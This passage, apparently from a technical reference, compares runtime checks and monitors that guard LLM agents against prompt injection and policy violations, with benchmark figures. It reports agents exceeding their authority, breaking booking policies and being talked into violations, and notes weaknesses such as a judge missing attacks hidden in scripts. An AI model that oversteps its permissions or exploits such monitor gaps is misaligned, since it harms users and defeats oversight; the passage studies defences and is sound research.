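| FORGE, provenance policy | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Benign utility 83.7% → 62.5%; attack success 14.1% → 0.9% |
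| FORGE, information-flow policy | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Benign utility 83.7% → 33.2%; attack success 14.1% → 0.6% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, Slack | gemma-4-26B | Benign utility 90.5% → 14.3%; attack success 70.5% → 0% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | The main configuration in its paper | Task success 84% → 77% |
| Tether | Two coding-agent benchmarks | Recorded sessions | Harmless sessions stopped: 2.3% and 5.0% |

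The designs can't be ranked from this table, because its rows differ in model, tasks and measure. For example, the FORGE and NOMOS teams both tested a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs in FORGE's tests, which used GPT-4o on all four kinds of task, and in 31.9% in NOMOS's tests, which used gemma on banking tasks.

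### Rules about business procedure

In FORGE's airline tests, almost all of the gain in success came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one call. Success in those 33 rose by 31.1 percentage points, enough to account for the average gain of 6.8 points across all 150. Success rose from 63.0% to 77.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 78.5% to 86.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 82.5% to 81.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

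An airline also needs its agent to succeed every time, so both teams report pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is:

```
pass^k  =  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts from the c successful ones. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts scores 75% on pass^1, 50% on pass^2 and 0% on pass^4. With FORGE, GPT-5.2's pass^4 on the airline tasks rose from 34% to 62%, but Gemini's fell from 76% to 68%.

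NOMOS reduced the share of booking changes that broke the airline policy from 234 of 353 to 3 of 116. The agent also made only a third as many changes, because the rules blocked 226 attempts. Its success rate on single attempts rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That gain could be due to chance, but the gains on pass^2 to pass^4 were statistically significant. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent with NOMOS made only 28 changes in 250 runs.

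That doubling may be less impressive than it looks. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones the agent should refuse. An agent that never changed a booking might therefore pass as many as 48% of the tasks, and both guarded agents scored just below that. The rules clearly prevented bad changes, but researchers would have to report success separately on tasks that require a change to show whether the rules also allowed good ones.

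The retail results don't have this problem, since the guarded agent made nearly as many changes as the unguarded one (582 versus 611). Task success stayed about the same (52.4% without the rules, 50.2% with them), but the benchmark counted 52 unguarded runs as successes even though they contained a violation. If only successes without a violation count, the rate rose from 41.0% to 47.8% with the rules. In most of those 52 runs, the agent made a second change after a single "yes" from the customer. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the unguarded rate is 47.1% and the gain almost disappears.

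NOMOS still let through 40 retail violations. Of these, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules, one about which card may receive a refund and one that forbids exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 involved the confirmation clause, mostly because the compiled rule didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address.

### The same checks on three agents

Hong and colleagues tested the simple checks described earlier on an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. They ran each agent with and without blocking, and kept the full policy in the prompt both times. In the runs without blocking, the checks still recorded violations so that the researchers could count them.

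Some checks needed an argument that the original tool didn't take, such as the user's ID. For these, the harness paused the run, went back one step and asked the model to make the call again with the extra argument. It then resumed with the original call, so the measurement didn't change what the agent did. If the model couldn't supply the argument, the run counted as a violation. If it couldn't reproduce the call in five more tries, the researchers marked the outcome as unknown.

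| Agent | Model | Unguarded runs with a violation | Task success, unguarded | Task success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20%, and 10% unknown | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23%, and 0.3% unknown | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every test. This follows from the method, since the same checks both measured and blocked violations. The tests didn't measure violations of rules that the checks don't cover. Task success didn't fall, which is more informative. The gains for the in-car and medical assistants were statistically significant, but the two airline gains could be due to chance.

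In the medical test, 39.0% of runs broke a rule when the assistant built its own web requests. Giving it eight narrower, purpose-built tools, without checks, lowered that to 23.0% but also lowered task success from 64% to 59%. Adding the checks raised task success to 67%.

### Recovering from a refusal

Blocking an action can help an agent finish its task because many violations are also mistakes. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that can't be canceled under the policy. Without a check, the tool cancels it, leaving the database wrong in a way the agent can't repair later in the run. A check leaves the database unchanged and gives the agent an error message instead of the tool's result.

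If the error message names the broken rule, the model can use it to choose its next step, such as explaining the refusal to the customer, looking up a missing fact or asking for a confirmation it skipped. With only "denied" to go on, it might repeat the call or give up. Hong and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation after reading the agents' traces. Comparing full and bare error messages would show how much the wording contributes.

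The agents that search US drug labels give the clearest example of recovery from blocked calls. In 15 runs without FORGE, they queried the labels 40 times without a supervisor's approval. In 15 runs with FORGE, the monitor blocked 40 calls, and the agents read the reason, obtained approval and tried again. They reached the right answer in all 15 runs, as they had without FORGE. The extra steps raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

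An agent can recover from a blocked action only if there is a permitted way to finish the task. It can ask for a missing approval, but a clear error message can't help if the rule forbids the only action that would complete the job.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act after reading untrusted text. Under the information-flow policy in FORGE's tests, which came from FIDES, an agent that has read an untrusted email can't answer it. The provenance policy can allow some actions after the agent has read untrusted text, because it checks each action separately for whether the user requested its effect and where its target came from. Agents completed 62.5% of the ordinary tasks under the provenance policy and 33.2% under the information-flow policy. The lower figure doesn't measure FIDES as a whole, which can also hide untrusted data from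 the planning model.

A cruder defence did well in the same tests. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use. Combined with the repeated request, this filter kept benign utility at 73.4% and let 3.1% of attacks succeed. A company that could tolerate that attack success rate would lose about 10 points of utility instead of the 21 lost under the provenance policy. But in NOMOS's banking tests, a tool filter reduced benign utility from 79.2% to 58.3% and let 11.8% of attacks through, so the result doesn't hold across set-ups.

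NOMOS's own costs varied just as widely:

| AgentDojo tasks | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The difference in blocked work between banking and Slack depends on who names the target of an action. In banking, the user has usually named the payee or paid them before, so a rule that allows only such payees rarely blocks legitimate payments. In Slack, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The agent has to find the link in a message, which is also how it would find an attacker's link. NOMOS's rule checks only whether the user named the target, so it treats both links the same way.

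The repair to the Slack rules, described earlier, reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. It also reduced benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 57.1% to 14.3%, or 3 of 21 tasks.

Blocking would probably cause fewer failed tasks for an agent whose user is available than it does in AgentDojo, where each task is a single instruction and nobody can answer questions. A real agent could ask, "Shall I open the link that Bob posted?", and complete many of the blocked tasks once the user replied. But if it asked every few minutes, people might approve its requests as carelessly as the Claude Code testers did.

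The scores for attacked runs can also mislead. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that some planted text replaces information the task requires. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the attack has overwritten, so the agent couldn't complete the payment even with a perfect defence. The benchmark can also count an attack as successful when the agent only attempted the harmful calls. With Llama as the agent, NOMOS's official attack success rate on Slack was 10.5%, although the monitor had blocked every harmful call in those runs.

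According to *NOMOS*, CaMeL's published results show utility losses of 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. Part of the loss depends on how well tools are documented, because CaMeL's planning model has to write a program that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that CaMeL needed a full description of what each tool returns to reach reasonable utility. Its developers regard writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job, but it may be a larger one for a company with hundreds of poorly documented tools.

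### False alarms at the command line

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded coding sessions through Tether and through Claude Code's automatic mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. They tested the judge both with its default instructions and with Tether's policy added.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% | 2.3% |
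| MonitoringBenchHonest | Judge, default | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Judge with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Judge, default | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Judge with the policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Giving the judge the policy reduced false alarms on both benchmarks, but the share of attacks it caught across the two combined fell from 91.6% to 89.2%, because it was inconsistent about network addresses outside the allowed list. The judge did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, with or without the policy.

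The test favoured Tether in two ways. The researchers left out the sessions that Tether can't model, and they refined its policy on benchmark sessions until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones, so new tasks could well produce more false alarms. Even so, Tether blocked more harmless LinuxArena sessions than the judge with the policy did.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from changes to protected files that the task hadn't mentioned, often made while installing a package. Seven came from contacting an undeclared website, and the other 17 came from the whole-disk searches described earlier. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user in the first two situations instead of blocking the action.

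When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions, and 10 of them contain an attack. At Tether's overall false-alarm rate of 4.7%, the monitor would stop about 470 harmless sessions and, at best, all 10 attacks. About 98% of the stopped sessions would be harmless, so staff reviewing them would soon expect every alarm to be false.

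### Time and money

Evaluating a compiled rule takes very little time and money. NOMOS takes about 3 microseconds per decision. With 32 agents working at once, FORGE's monitor typically responded in 0.19 milliseconds, or 0.72 milliseconds when measured from the agent's side. On τ²-bench, FORGE added less than 7% to running time and less than 4% to model costs.

Most of the added running time comes from what the agent does after a refusal. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.93 seconds with the repeated request alone, 7.70 with FORGE's provenance policy added and 10.18 with the information-flow policy. The median rose by only about 6% under the provenance policy, so a minority of runs must have become much longer. Sistla and colleagues say Tether's tracing also slowed their experiments, though faster methods exist.

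A model judge adds a model call to each decision. The NOMOS developers' version of PolicyGuard made 347 such calls in 250 airline conversations, and the average conversation took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 under the compiled rules, the 74% increase mentioned earlier. Task success was about the same under both. When the developers switched to a judge that could run on their own machines, the share of tasks that succeeded five times in a row fell to 16%, half the 32% under the compiled rules. A company that can't send customer conversations to an outside model would have to consider that drop.

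Compiled rules move work from run time to preparation. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, which were free on a local model and cost $1.02 on a commercial one. Those figures exclude the work of listing the conditions, writing the code that evaluates them and reviewing the rules. For a policy that changes every week, that work could easily outweigh the extra seconds a judge takes.

### Whether better models make the checks unnecessary

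In Hong and colleagues' airline tests, 52% of runs with GPT-4o had a violation, compared with 20% with GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure could be as high as 30%, because the outcome of another 10% of runs was unknown. Even at 30%, switching models substantially reduced violations without anyone writing a rule.

The benefit of the checks in those tests also shrank, from 12 points of task success with GPT-4o to 2 with GPT-5. On an optimistic reading, these trends will continue until the checks have almost nothing to catch. In FORGE's airline tests, the rules did not improve the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model without them. Palumbo and colleagues left out τ²-bench's telecoms tasks because the best published success rate already exceeded 98%.

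Sceptics can reply that a high success rate doesn't rule out violations, as the 52 retail runs show, and that averages over cooperative users are weak evidence about hostile ones. When simulated users tried to talk the medical assistant into breaking a rule, GPT-5 broke one in 62% of runs, compared with 23% on ordinary tasks. GPT-5.2, a later model, gained 14.5 points from FORGE's airline rules. In the tests described at the start of this reference, agents still exceeded their authority in 10.5% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so neither side can infer the current violation rate from these results.

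Whether to drop a check as models improve depends on the check. If a model never tries to cancel a ticket it shouldn't, the rule against doing so never fires and adds only a few microseconds. Such rules interfere less as models improve. But a strict rule against acting on targets the agent found while reading will block a legitimate Slack message no matter how good the model is. As models get better at ignoring planted instructions, that rule prevents less harm but blocks just as much legitimate work.

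A rough comparison puts the two effects together:

```
a check is worth its cost when   v × H  >  b × C
```

Here v is the share of runs in which the check prevents a violation, H is the average harm from one, b is the share of runs in which the check blocks proper work, and C is the cost of sorting out one such block. Suppose a check wrongly blocks 5% of runs and each block costs $10 in staff time, for an average of 50 cents per run. If the check prevents a violation in 20% of runs, it is worthwhile once the average violation does more than $2.50 of harm. If a better model reduces v to 0.1%, the harm has to exceed $500. Few mistaken credits cost that much, but a leaked patient database costs far more. An attacker can also raise v by trying repeatedly, so a company shouldn't estimate v from ordinary traffic alone.

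### A test across generations of models

Researchers could decide between the two readings by running several generations of models, including the newest, on the same tasks with the same written policy. Each model would do the tasks once with the policy only in its prompt and once with the checks switched on. A simulated user would answer the agent's questions, so a blocked agent could ask a question instead of failing the task. In separate runs, attackers would adapt their text to each setup.

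To compare the approaches, people who hadn't written the checks would judge the actions, count how many acceptable ones were blocked and how many violations were missed, and report task success separately for tasks that require a change. They would also count the questions the agent asks the user, since an agent that asks about everything can score well on the other measures.

The greater the risk from a violation, the more test runs are needed. If a model completes 50 runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Hong and colleagues paid roughly $80 for each pass through a benchmark of 50 to 300 tasks. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost between $800 and $4,800 per model, excluding pay for the people who judge the actions.

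If the newest models broke almost no rules even under adaptive attack, companies could drop the checks that block the most legitimate work and keep those that block almost none as a backup. If violations levelled off at a few percent, or stayed low only until someone attacked, companies would still need the checks, and it would be more useful to research how to make them block less legitimate work.
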